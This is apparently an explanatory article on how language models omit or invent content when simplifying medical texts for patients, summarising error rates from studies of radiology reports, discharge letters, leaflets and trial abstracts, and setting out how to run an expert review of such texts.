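A text can omit a warning without containing a false sentence. The abstract supports every sentence of the repaired drug X summary, so a reviewer has to start from the source text to find the missing bleeding figures. The summary needs one more sentence: "About 25 in every 1,000 people on drug X had major bleeding, compared with 15 in every 1,000 on the dummy pill."

Omissions can do more harm in a letter that contains instructions. Suppose a patient starts drug X in hospital and goes home with this:

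> Repeat blood count in two weeks. Stop drug X if haemoglobin is below 100 g/L. Attend the emergency department the same day if stools turn black.

A model might simplify it to:

> You will need another blood test. Look out for black stools.

Both sentences are correct, but the patient no longer knows when to have the test or what result would mean stopping the drug. Black stools can be a sign of bleeding in the gut, and a patient who doesn't know this might wait until the next appointment to mention them.

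Instructions like these are easy to lose in simplification because a threshold looks like technical detail and an "if" clause makes a sentence longer. The reviewer can mark every harm, date, cut-off value, "if" and instruction in the source text, then look for each in the simplified text. Signs of an omission in the simplified text include a benefit with no harm beside it, a test with no date, or a warning that doesn't tell the patient what to do.

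Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, used GPT-4 to write 450 clinical notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. Doctors looked for statements in the notes that the transcripts didn't support, and for relevant statements in the transcripts that the notes had left out. They classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

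The doctors found 1,712 omissions, 286 of them major, and 191 unsupported statements, 84 of them major. Unsupported statements were more likely than omissions to be major, but there were more than three times as many major omissions. A reviewer who looked only for invented material would have missed most of the major errors in these notes.

### Thinner answers for some readers

How much a model leaves out may depend partly on how the reader words the request. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded 60 low-risk health questions, such as one about the age limits for HPV vaccination, without changing the medical need. Some versions used correct medical terms and a clear structure, while others sounded like a person with low health literacy. They also varied the language (English or Chinese), formality and framing, which gave 4,320 prompts for each of five models.

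A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. When a question's wording suggested low health literacy, the score for missing key information rose by 0.12 points, and the answers were also less complete and offered fewer concrete next steps. The models almost never avoided a question. Two medically trained reviewers checked 230 answers for accuracy and found no factual errors.

The effect is small, but it appeared in all five models and both languages. The gap between the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, was 0.79 points, nearly seven times as large as the effect. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether people understood less or made worse decisions. Informal wording did not change the score for missing information, so the lack of medical vocabulary seems to matter more than a casual tone.

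The judge may have contributed to the gap by marking down plain language. The scoring rules did not treat accessible wording as a fault, and the judge exactly matched human raters' scores 73–83% of the time on the three measures of missing content. This agreement is good but can't rule out a bias of a tenth of a point.

Xu and colleagues also tried prompting the models to keep the medical content the same while adapting the language to the user. This reduced missing information in four of the five models, by about 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but made DeepSeek V4 Pro slightly worse. A hospital that adopts an instruction like this should test it on the model it uses.

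The benchmark used questions without a source text, so its results may not apply to simplifying a report. If they do, patients who paste a report into a chatbot at home are more exposed to errors than those who receive a letter from a hospital, because a hospital can use the same prompt for every patient.

### Invented claims

Models can add several kinds of unsupported material to the drug X summary:

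- Reassurance: "Most of the bleeding was mild." The abstract reports only major bleeding.
- A cause: "Drug X prevents strokes by thinning the blood." This is plausible, since blood thinners do prevent some strokes and cause bleeding, but the abstract contains nothing about how the drug works.
- Advice: "Ask your doctor about switching from aspirin." The trial compared drug X with placebo.
- A wrong explanation claim: "major bleeding, such as a nosebleed". Most nosebleeds are minor, so a patient might think the main harm in the trial was trivial.

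Salvi and colleagues list similar errors, including calling a rare disease common and describing a product as "FDA approved" when the source has "FDA allowed".

Invented claims are hard to spot because they are usually well written. Ondov and colleagues point out that older, rule-based simplification software tended to make grammatical mistakes, whereas language models mostly make factual mistakes in fluent prose. Language models learn to predict likely next words, and trial reports often include phrases such as "was well tolerated". This may be why a model adds "and is safe" when simplifying an abstract that doesn't support it. In Ondov and colleagues' contest, the most fluent systems were also generally accurate, which makes the remaining errors more dangerous if readers stop checking.

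Williams found that unsupported claims were the most serious problem in 1,800 trial summaries that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for patients, providers and payers. The summaries covered 200 trials in cancer, mental illness and type 2 diabetes. The models had instructions to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data.

An annotator then scored a sample on six dimensions, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Unsupported claims had the worst average, 1.55, which means that at least 45% of the sampled summaries received the lowest score. Factual accuracy was next at 2.29, while selective reporting and the handling of statistics both averaged above 2.7.

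However, Williams had only one annotator score a small sample of 51 pairs of trial record and summary, about 17 per model, so there is no measure of whether a second person would have agreed. The category of unsupported claims is also broad, and the score doesn't separate harmless background from false reassurance. Williams's example is a mechanism of action that the trial record doesn't mention, which could be true and even helpful to a patient.

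Williams also gave the models related research abstracts as background, which slightly improved the summaries' scores on an automatic test of whether the trial record supports each sentence. But those scores had almost no correlation with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims (−0.06), so the improvement is not evidence that the models invented less.

The explanations that a model adds are a particular weak point. Chan and colleagues found that the source abstract supported 98% of the claims GPT-5.2 restated from it, but their judge could verify only 64% of the explanations the model added. When they gave the model a profile of the reader and asked it to personalise the summary, these figures fell to 95% and 51%. An unverified explanation may still be true, because the judge checked each claim against only five PubMed passages.

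The finding also does not mean that models should stop explaining. Lay readers in the same study answered more comprehension questions correctly after asking a chatbot questions and getting a personal summary from it than after reading an expert-written summary. Practice could explain part of the difference, since everyone read the expert summaries first.

### Tracing the 1.47% figure

Williams cites a much lower rate of invented material in clinical text, 1.47%. This figure comes from Asgari and colleagues, whose doctors found 191 unsupported sentences among the 12,999 in the 450 GPT-4 notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, gives the same figure as the low end of a range that reaches 61.6%.

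That rate is per sentence. Notes averaged about 29 sentences, so the 84 major errors could have affected up to 19% of the notes. Of the unsupported sentences, 43% were fabrications and 30% were negations, which contradicted something said in the consultation. Major errors were most common in the plan, which contains the instructions.

The figure is also an average over 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows. In one, the model listed facts from the transcript before writing the note, which was supposed to help, but the 25 notes contained 54 of the 191 unsupported sentences. One of the best setups produced only three unsupported sentences in 25 notes and no major omissions. Asgari and colleagues had refined its prompt by repeated testing on a small set of consultations, so it might do worse on new ones.

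The 1.47% therefore applies to a 2023 version of GPT-4 writing notes for clinicians, averaged over good and bad prompts. It is not an estimate for patient texts, which need more paraphrasing and explanation. A clinician can also check a note against their memory of the consultation, which a patient reading a simplified scan report can't do.

### Why false reassurance goes unnoticed

Patients will probably ask a doctor about a false alarm, but they have no reason to ask about false reassurance. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that a patient wrongly reassured by a chatbot may never connect a later delayed diagnosis with that conversation. Patient complaints are therefore a poor way to find these errors.

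DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet, replaced table salt with sodium bromide, and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what the chatbot wrote.

Before patients read a simplified text, a reviewer can look for invented claims by checking each statement for supporting words in the source. A statement without support may still be a legitimate explanation, but the reviewer has to check it against a medical reference. Words used to reassure, explain or instruct, such as "safe", "mild", "because" and "should", deserve particular attention.

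## How often errors have been found

Researchers have found errors in anywhere from under 1% to 40% of AI-simplified medical texts. The studies used different models and documents, and they also defined errors differently. For example, one research team may count an omission as an error while another considers it a sensible cut.

### Radiology reports

The largest set of figures comes from a meta-analysis by Alabed and colleagues, which combines the results of separate studies into one estimate. Of its 38 studies, 17 looked for errors, meaning inaccurate, missing or fabricated information. Pooling 13 of these gave an error rate of 7.2% (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 10.0%).

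The 13 studies found errors in 353 of 7,774 reports, or 4.5%. Alabed and colleagues' estimate of 7.2% is higher because they used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true rate varies from study to study and gives small studies more weight than their share of the reports. Their estimate is roughly the rate in a typical study. The smaller studies therefore probably had higher error rates, perhaps because their reviewers read each report more closely.

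The pooled rate of clinically significant errors, which could change the diagnosis or its severity, was 0.9% (0.6% to 1.5%), or 38 of 4,037 reports. At that rate, a hospital that sent out 50,000 simplified reports a year would send about 450 with such an error. The interval is narrow because the two studies behind it covered many reports, but two studies are too few to show how much the rate varies between hospitals, models and types of scan.

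Clinicians also rated the simplified reports for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the mean across 27 studies was 4.45. The mean doesn't show how many reports were wrong. For example, 100 reports would have a mean of 4.8 if 95 scored 5 and five scored 1, but also if 80 scored 5 and 20 scored 4, in which case none would be badly wrong.

Clinicians gave lower scores on the questions closest to a decision about patients, with a mean of 3.93 for whether the reports were suitable to release and 3.79 for whether they had no potential for harm. Alabed and colleagues attribute this to worries about errors, oversimplification and patients reading results without context. These means come from only 165 and 122 reports, and their confidence intervals overlap with the one for accuracy, so the drop may partly reflect different reports and raters. Only three studies asked about release and six about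 harm, compared with 27 for accuracy.

*Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline* (Garg, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, that rewrites CT reports in English and Hindi for people with colorectal cancer. Two radiologists compared 100 outputs with the original reports and gave a mean accuracy score of 4.77, but three outputs contained serious errors. One wrongly treated the patient as having had surgery, one described thickening left by an operation as a recurrence of the cancer, and one presented a thickened bladder wall as a sign that the disease was progressing.

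The radiologists approved 92 of the 100 outputs without changes, and Garg and colleagues describe the other eight as needing "minor language edits". The false report of a recurrence seems to be one of those eight. Correcting it may take only a few words, but a patient who read the uncorrected version would have believed their cancer was back.

The most worrying rates in radiology come from *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification of Oncologic CT* (2025), by Philipp Prucker and colleagues. In the trial, 200 adults with cancer received either their standard CT report or a version simplified by Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that hospitals can run on their own computers. A radiologist had to review each simplified version. The trial was quasi-randomised because the researchers assigned patients to the two groups alternately, so staff could predict which version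 the next patient would get.

Radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%. They classed 4% of reports as having a severe factual error and 4% as having a severe omission, so between 4 and 8 of the 100 reports had a severe fault, depending on how many had both. Even 4% is more than four times the 0.9% in the meta-analysis, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 9.8%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Cancer staging reports often track several tumours across several scans, which gives a model more to get wrong than a report on a single fracture.

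Patients who received the simplified version took a median of two minutes to read it instead of seven. They also rated their own understanding much higher, but these ratings are not evidence of accuracy. The team advises patients not to use a chatbot such as ChatGPT in place of a doctor to simplify their reports (Technical University of Munich [TUM], 2025).

Naidu and colleagues, whose review covers some of the same studies as the meta-analysis, report clinically relevant hallucinations and distorted qualifiers in about 2–7% of simplified radiology texts. These errors were more of a problem in reports on bones, joints and muscles. Together with the Munich trial, this suggests that 0.9% is an optimistic estimate for serious errors.

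### Letters, leaflets, guidelines and abstracts

For discharge letters, most of the available figures are doctors' opinions of whole texts. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, Rust, Frings and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to simplify 20 German summaries for heart patients, once by giving it the whole summary and once by giving it one section at a time. Twelve doctors rated the simplified texts against the originals, with three doctors rating each text.

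| Doctors agreed that the text was | Whole summary at once | One section at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% of ratings | 80% of ratings |
| Complete | 78% | 92% |
| Harmless | 83% | 88% |

The 15–20% figures are shares of ratings, not summaries, and count "neutral" ratings as not agreeing, so they don't show that 15–20% of the simplified summaries were wrong. But in 12–17% of ratings, doctors did not rate the text as harmless, which is a lot for a text that a heart patient takes home. Working section by section gave more complete texts, but they were about three times as long as the originals, with a median of 866 words compared with 287.

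Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, had reviewers mark individual errors instead. A molecular tumour board is a group of specialists who recommend cancer treatment based on genetic changes in the tumour. Seven oncologists checked 50 patient versions of German board reports. Llama 3.3 70B, which scored best of eight models on automatic measures, wrote all 50 versions. Errors were critical if they put the patient at risk of harm. Explanations added to help the reader did not count as errors.

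When the prompt contained only instructions, 5 of 25 texts (20%) had at least one critical error. When it also contained an expert-written example for each section, 10 of 25 (40%) did. With so few texts, the confidence intervals are wide (roughly 9% to 39% and 23% to 59%), and the difference could be due to chance. But the examples improved most of the automatic scores, including those for similarity to expert-written versions, so someone choosing a prompt on those scores alone would have picked the one that produced more texts with critical errors.

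Accuracy rates for patient leaflets vary the most. Krenn and colleagues found 31 studies, 20 of which checked the content, and reported accuracy of 48% to 100%. The 48% comes from a study of only seven radiology leaflets, in which experts rated Gemini's versions for accuracy or suitability. They judged at most 14% of the versions inaccurate, so not all the low ratings were for factual errors.

Eight studies reported no factual errors in leaflets simplified by GPT-4, but three of them used only 20 leaflets each. A model that makes errors in 14% of leaflets would still have about a 5% chance of producing 20 without any, so these three studies can't rule out an error rate too high for hospital use.

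Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, asked GPT-4 to make 20 guidelines clearer without altering their content. The guidelines came from the UK health service's guide to injectable medicines and were meant for health staff, mainly nurses. Three intensive care pharmacists then compared 153 subsections with the originals. At least one pharmacist found a clinically relevant omission in 20% of subsections, a change in meaning in 12% and an addition in 5%. An automatic similarity measure had scored every revised guideline between 0.88 and 0.96 out of 1, so a high score on such a measure is weak evidence that no instruction is missing.

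Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026) describes an evaluation by a Madrid university, published in *Scientific Reports*. The researchers used 50 Spanish clinical cases, each with three plain-language versions written by specialists. These specialists had more than 25 years of experience, according to *MEDICLARO CORPUS* (2026), which describes the data. The team trained four families of small models on these versions and found three faults in all four: oversimplification, invented or altered clinical data, and incoherent text. The published account doesn't give rates for these faults. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as Llama 3.3 70B, so the results may not carry over to larger systems.

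The highest error rates are for omissions from research abstracts. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Prevalent knowledge omissions*, had six models rewrite 100 abstracts in eight ways, such as for a middle-school reader or at greater length. They broke each text into small facts linking a disease to a related factor, such as a cause, symptom or drug. On average, the rewritten texts lost about half of these facts and gained about 10% that the originals did not support. Versions with a changed length, including those the models were told to expand, lost at least 32% of the facts. Chen and Wang then wrote prompts that targeted the most common losses, but these made no significant difference.

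Losing half the facts does not mean that patients lose half of what they need, because the largest group of lost facts concerned causes and disease mechanisms, which a lay reader can often do without. The next largest group concerned complications and risk factors, many of which patients do need. GPT-4 also extracted and matched the facts, with human checks on samples, so the count contains some errors.

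### Human writers for comparison

A 6% error rate is hard to judge without knowing how often people make mistakes doing the same job. Few studies provide that comparison, and most measure something other than errors.

Cochrane publishes systematic reviews of medical research and requires a plain-language summary with each one. Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, had GPT-4o write new summaries of 18 reviews from their abstracts. Two members of a Cochrane editorial group scored the new and published summaries without knowing which were which.

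The scorers rated the summary of results sufficient in 94% of assessments of the GPT-4o versions and 61% of assessments of the human-written ones. They rated the coverage of the evidence's limits sufficient in 64% and 36%, respectively. Human writers thus often left out the same kind of qualifier that models drop, so it would be a double standard to fault only the AI text for this.

The result suggests that a well-prompted model followed Cochrane's instructions better than the human authors did, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o was more accurate. The checklist covered structure, style and content but had no item for factual errors, so a summary with a wrong number could have scored full marks. The researchers had also refined their prompt using the same Cochrane guidance they based the checklist on, and the two scorers were co-authors of the paper.

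The guidelines that people revised by hand in Jones and colleagues' study were about as readable as the GPT-4 versions. But the pharmacists looked for lost content only in the GPT-4 versions, so there is no human error rate to compare with the 20%. Mass General Research Institute's *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy* describes a 2026 study that did compare AI with human work, but on translation into Spanish. Blinded evaluations found no significant difference between the two.

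### Why the rates differ

The table sets some of these rates side by side.

| Text | Source | Model | Number checked | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | Alabed and colleagues | mostly GPT models | 7,774 reports | any inaccurate, missing or fabricated information | 7.2% |
| Radiology reports | Alabed and colleagues | mostly GPT models | 4,037 reports | could alter diagnosis or severity | 0.9% |
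| Cancer CT reports | *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification of Oncologic CT* | Llama 3.3 70B | 100 reports | severe factual error | 4% |
| Colorectal CT reports | Garg and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 reports | inaccurate statement | 3% |
| Colorectal CT reports | Garg and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 reports | minor finding left out | 39% |
| Tumour board reports | Pakull and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 25 per prompt | at least one error that risks harm | 20% or 40% |
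| Medicine guidelines | Jones and colleagues | GPT-4 | 153 subsections | omission, according to any of three pharmacists | 20% |
| Research abstracts | Chen and Wang | six models | 100 abstracts | missing fact about a disease | about 50% of facts |

Reported error rates vary partly because studies count errors in different units. In Asgari and colleagues' GPT-4 notes, major unsupported statements made up under 1% of sentences but could have affected up to 19% of notes. Similarly, in Pakull and colleagues' data, 16% of paragraphs had an error of some kind, but 40% of whole texts had a critical error when the prompt included examples.

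The unit also explains why longer documents tend to do worse. If each sentence has a probability *p* of containing an error, and errors occur independently, the chance that a text of *n* sentences contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each sentence independently has a 1% chance of containing an error, a 10-sentence text has a 10% chance of at least one error and a 40-sentence text has a 33% chance. Errors in real texts probably cluster, so the true increase is likely smaller. But a rate from short X-ray reports will still understate the risk for a long discharge letter, and a prompt that triples the output's length gives the model more chances to make an error.

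The severity threshold can affect the error rate even more. Garg and colleagues deliberately left out minor findings to keep the text readable, and 39% of their simplified reports lacked at least one, such as a kidney cyst. A team that counted every omission would have reported a rate more than ten times the 3% for inaccurate statements. The line between minor and major omissions is also not always clear. Garg and colleagues report that no simplified version missed a clinically relevant finding, yet for one patient with widespread cancer in the lining of the abdomen, the text left out some of the affected sites. The radiologists accepted this to keep the text readable, but another reviewer could fairly have called it an error.

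Error rates also depend on the number of reviewers and the rule for combining their verdicts. Counting only the problems that all three pharmacists found would have cut the omission rate in Jones and colleagues' guidelines from 20% to 5%, and the rate of changes in meaning from 12% to zero. Of the 55 problems, 36 were spotted by only one pharmacist. The standard agreement statistics were still high, between 0.87 and 0.97, because the pharmacists agreed that most subsections had no problems.

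A reviewer who is alone in flagging a problem may be fussy, or may be the only one to notice a real omission. In medicine, ignoring a real omission is riskier than checking a false alarm, so the 20% figure is the better guide to how much a checker should look into, and the 5% figure is closer to a minimum. Naidu and colleagues cite a kappa of only about 0.3 between clinicians who rated simplified radiology texts, so published rates from a single reviewer deserve particular caution.

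Language probably affects error rates, though the evidence is thin. In Krenn and colleagues' review, most studies of GPT-4 found few or no factual errors, but the only one to test Spanish leaflets alone found that just 52% of the content was correct. Garg and colleagues found acceptable quality in 96 of 100 English versions and 93 of 100 Hindi ones, a gap that chance could easily explain. But an English-only check would have missed the wrongly assumed surgery, which appeared only in Hindi, and the stilted literal translations that reviewers objected to.

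Accuracy also varied by model. In the radiology meta-analysis, GPT-4 had a mean rating of 4.77, against 4.09 for GPT-3.5. These figures mostly come from different studies with different reports, so they don't isolate the effect of the model, but a gap that large probably reflects real progress.

### Newer models

No study appears to have measured error rates in radiology reports, discharge letters or patient leaflets simplified by a model released in 2026. The radiology studies in the meta-analysis date from 2022 to 2025, and 35 of the 38 used OpenAI's GPT models, most often GPT-4. The most recent scan-report study cited here with published error rates is by Garg and colleagues, who used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote some of Williams's trial summaries, but the scored sample was very small.

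The nearest evidence comes from a different task, answering health questions at different reading levels. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 400 questions about eye problems from YouTube comments. More than 98% of the answers by GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 were factually accurate, compared with 84–90% for gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Asking for easier language did not noticeably reduce the accuracy of the two stronger models.

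Those models had no source text to stay faithful to, and other language models scored their answers. An answer could also leave out details and still count as accurate. The 98% figure therefore suggests that false statements were rare, but it doesn't measure omissions, which were the most common fault in several of the studies of simplified texts.

Stronger models may also be slow to reach hospital patients. Pakull and colleagues argue that German and European data protection rules make it difficult to use closed models such as GPT-4 with real patient records, which leaves most hospitals there with models they can run themselves. For those hospitals, the error rates for Llama 3.3 70B (severe factual errors in 4% of reports and critical ones in 20–40% of texts) may be more relevant than results from frontier chatbots.

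## Running an expert review

The omission rate in Jones and colleagues' guidelines depended on whether an omission counted when one pharmacist identified it or only when all three agreed. An expert review needs a rule for handling such disagreements before the reading starts.

In a sound review, the organisers write a scoring guide, choose reviewers and train them on shared texts. At least two reviewers then rate each text independently, without knowing who or what wrote it. Finally, they settle their disagreements and record how serious each error is.

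### Whole-text ratings or marked errors

The quickest method is to ask reviewers to rate the whole text, as Rust and colleagues did with discharge summaries, but a rating doesn't identify the problem. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (Han, 2026), pairs of cardiologists rated AI summaries of intensive care notes from 1 to 4. The mean for completeness was 3.04, which doesn't show what was missing or from which summaries.

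Marking individual errors takes longer but shows what to fix. Salvi and colleagues had two physicians highlight the faulty words in each summary, tag them with an error type and write a correction, so the review also produced corrected text.

Their guide separates errors that a reviewer can find by comparing the summary with the abstract, such as contradictions, omissions and wrong numbers, from errors that take medical knowledge to spot, such as a bad definition. But some of the 11 types overlap. A reviewer could tag "and is safe" in the drug X summary as a contradiction, a hallucination or a jump to a conclusion. Two reviewers who found the same error could appear to disagree because they chose different types, so a guide should have a rule for choosing between types or use fewer types.

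Reviewers should also write down a reason for each decision. One reviewer checked a summary of a trial comparing two injections for knee pain. The reviewer accepted its description of the treatments but noted that it left out an anaesthetic given with both, which the reviewer said "doesn't seem very important". Without that note, the score would look like a clear pass.

A guide also has to define the unit that reviewers score. In the contest that Ondov and colleagues ran, each system rewrote abstracts sentence by sentence. Raters gave each rewritten sentence −1, 0 or 1 for properties such as faithfulness and completeness, and the organisers converted the averages to a scale from 0 to 100. In 2023 the raters judged accuracy on only the three sentences per abstract most relevant to a patient's question. In 2024 they judged every sentence of 400 abstracts.

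Some errors are easy to see when reviewers compare each simplified sentence with its source. One source sentence reported only that 308 women had a medical examination a month after giving birth. A system built on GPT-3.5 added that 61.4% of them had neck and shoulder pain, although it had not yet received the results. Reviewers reading the whole text could mistake that figure for a real finding, but comparing it with the source sentence shows that it was invented.

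The contest did not allow merging sentences, so the method is harder to apply to ordinary simplified texts, which often merge them. A sentence can also contain several claims, and a single score doesn't show which one is wrong. For example, "Drug X cuts your risk of stroke by a third and is safe" has a correct figure and a false reassurance, but a score of 0 would cover both. Splitting every sentence into claims is slow for people, so a reasonable compromise is to read sentence by sentence and record each error separately. Reviewers also need to read the source text the same way to catch omissions.

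### Scoring a trial summary by its parts

Doctors often frame a clinical question by its population, intervention, comparator and outcome (PICO). *FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns these four parts into a scoring guide for plain-language summaries of trials.

| Part | What the reviewer looks for | In the drug X abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Population | who took part, including their condition and characteristics such as age | adults over 65 |
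| Intervention | the treatment under test | drug X for two years |
| Comparator | what the researchers compared it with | placebo |
| Outcome | what the researchers measured | stroke and major bleeding |

Each part gets a score from 1 to 4:

- 4: the summary describes it accurately.
- 3: the description is vague or somewhat inaccurate.
- 2: the description is severely inaccurate or lacks a critical detail.
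- 1: the summary doesn't mention it.

Reviewers separately score how accurately the summary reports the trial's results, on a similar scale, because a summary can name the right outcomes and still report them wrongly. For example, it could mention major bleeding but swap the figures for the two groups. Reviewers also highlight anything the model added and judge whether it is correct.

Joseph and colleagues applied the guide to 345 summaries that three models from 2023, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca, wrote of 115 trial abstracts. GPT-4 described interventions and outcomes better than populations and comparators. For example, one trial compared general healthy-eating advice with several levels of personalised advice, one of which used a gene test. GPT-4's summary left out the general advice and described a comparison between people with and without the gene, so a reader could not tell what the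 trial tested. GPT-4 also added at least one incorrect statement to 31% of its summaries.

Alpaca had the highest average accuracy score, 3.53 against 3.33 for GPT-4 and 3.00 for Llama 2, but it mostly copied sentences from the abstract and deleted others. Its summaries were slightly harder to read than the originals by the Flesch–Kincaid formula. Accuracy scores therefore need to be reported with a measure of readability, because a model can score well on accuracy by simplifying very little.

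A summary that scored 4 on four parts but left out the results entirely would still average 3.4, which is higher than GPT-4's overall figure. The number of summaries that scored 1 or 2 on any part is more useful to report than the average.

Joseph and colleagues also used these ratings to test how well automatic measures could replace reviewers. They calculated rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the summaries in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Four older automatic measures correlated with the reviewers' average scores at 0.22 to 0.41. GPT-4, used as a judge, reached 0.62, and 0.63 when it first extracted the PICO parts from both texts. Most of the older measures ranked the three models in the same order as the reviewers, so they could help a hospital choose between models, but not decide whether a particular summary is accurate. GPT-4 is now an old model,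 so its results don't show what a current judge can do.

PICO suits trials, but other documents need their own list of items to check. For a scan report, the list could cover the finding, its location, how certain the radiologist is, any change since the last scan and the next step. For a discharge letter, it could cover the diagnosis, medicines and doses, tests and their dates, and warning signs.

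### Recording severity

A 2 on the PICO scale means readers would misunderstand the trial, not necessarily that they would be harmed. Salvi and colleagues' error types don't indicate severity either, so an incorrect synonym and an incorrect dose each count as one error. Asgari and colleagues divided errors in clinical notes into major and minor, and Pakull and colleagues counted those that put a patient at risk. A three-level scale combines these ideas. Its examples use the instructions for drug X from the invented discharge letter.

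| Severity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | the patient would understand and do the same things | "repeat blood count" becomes "another blood test" |
| Clinically significant | it could change the patient's understanding of the diagnosis, its severity or the right action | "in two weeks" disappears, so the patient has the test late |
| Critical | it could lead to serious harm if the patient relied on the text | "attend the emergency department the same day" becomes "tell your doctor at your next visit" |

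Reviewers should judge severity by what a patient might do after reading only the simplified text. A clinician may think an error is harmless because it is obvious to them, but the patient won't have the same knowledge. Each reviewer should record a severity rating before any discussion. If they still disagree afterwards, it is safer to keep the higher rating.

### Choosing the reviewers

Joseph and colleagues employed two fifth-year medical students, Ondov and colleagues hired science writers for their 2023 contest, and Salvi and colleagues used practising physicians. Researchers don't seem to have compared specialists with generalists on the same simplified texts, so the choice between them rests mostly on reasoning.

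Specialists are better able to recognise a wrong definition or judge how much an omission matters. But they tend to read broad claims more narrowly than patients do, so they may not notice when the simplified text leaves out an age limit.

A careful generalist can compare numbers, dates and qualifiers as well as a specialist can, and is more likely to notice what the text leaves unexplained. Pairing one specialist with one generalist covers errors that either might miss alone. If specialist time is scarce, the generalist can make the first comparison and the specialist can check the explanations and the severity of any errors.

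Patients should also take part, but they should answer different questions from the experts. Han studied summaries that GPT-4o mini wrote from two consecutive days of progress notes for each of 50 children in a cardiac intensive care unit. Two cardiologists and two parents of heart patients reviewed each summary alongside the notes. The parents answered three questions about helpfulness, with scores of 3.25 to 3.36 out of 4, while the cardiologists answered one, with a score of 2.97. The cardiologists also scored accuracy at 3.19 and the need for revision at 2.96, where 4 meant no revision was needed.

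Han concludes that reviews by clinicians alone may underestimate the value of such summaries to families. This is plausible because the parents knew what it is like to wait for news on a ward. But none of them had a medical background, and Han did not ask them to rate accuracy, so they may have given higher scores partly because they could not spot errors and gaps. They were also reading about other people's children, and were more comfortable with AI than the cardiologists were.

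Lay readers also struggled to check facts in *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025). Two people without medical training compared AI summaries and had trouble finding factual errors in the longer documents, which the researchers dropped from that part of the study. In the shorter ones, the lay readers tended to favour extra detail and fluent writing, while the medical experts favoured clinical accuracy.

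Patients help most by showing what the text leads a reader to believe. Reviewers can ask them "Who is this drug for?", "Could it harm you?" and "What would you do next?" A wrong answer points to a problem even if every sentence is accurate. Chan and colleagues' study showed that asking patients whether they understood is less informative.

### Training and independent rating

Training reveals faults in the guide as well as differences between reviewers. Joseph and colleagues had both medical students score the same 30 summaries and found low agreement on the PICO questions. They rewrote the instructions and had the students score those summaries again, along with 30 more. Agreement improved, but the students still differed over populations and outcomes, so the researchers had them discuss their largest disagreements. Both students then scored 15 new summaries on their own.

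Salvi and colleagues ran two practice rounds on 32 summaries, meeting after each to agree on what the error labels meant. Ondov and colleagues had all four raters score one abstract and then discuss it on a video call. Raters still disagreed about how to score the simplicity of a passage that was too long but had short sentences. The organisers solved this the next year by scoring brevity separately.

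After training, reviewers should work alone. If each catches 60% of the errors and they miss errors independently, two reviewers will catch 84% between them. That benefit shrinks if one reviewer sees the other's marks first.

Reviewers should not know whether a person or a model wrote the text, because their opinion of AI could affect their scores. Ondov and colleagues mixed human rewrites with the systems' output in a second round of judging. The best system scored 97.7 out of 100 for accuracy, and the four sets of human rewrites averaged 96.2. The same system had scored 94.9 in the first round, with different raters. The change of raters and timing moved its score by about twice the gap between the system and the human average, so a hospital should not compare scores from two separate panels.

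If all of a hospital's texts come from a model, it can't hide that from the reviewers, but it can hide which model or prompt produced each text. If it wants to compare two versions, it should also show them in random order, as Chen and colleagues did.

When reviewers disagree, they can reread the source text together. If they still disagree, a third person can decide. They should not use a majority vote to decide what counts as an error, because that would discard any error only one of them noticed. They should also keep their original scores, since agreement after a discussion is not evidence that they would have agreed without it.

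Having two readers for every text is expensive, so researchers often use two for only a sample. In Joseph and colleagues' work, both students scored the same 75 of the 345 summaries. Salvi and colleagues measured agreement on 40 of their 2,000. A shared sample is enough to test the guide, but the remaining texts get only one reader, so texts that carry more risk should get two.

### Measuring agreement

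Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 simplified sentences and mark those that contain an error.

| | B marks an error | B marks none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks an error | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| A marks none | 3 | 88 | 91 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

*Percentage agreement* is the share of sentences on which two reviewers made the same decision, here (4 + 88) / 100 = 92%. Because most sentences have no error, two careless reviewers who marked very little would also agree most of the time.

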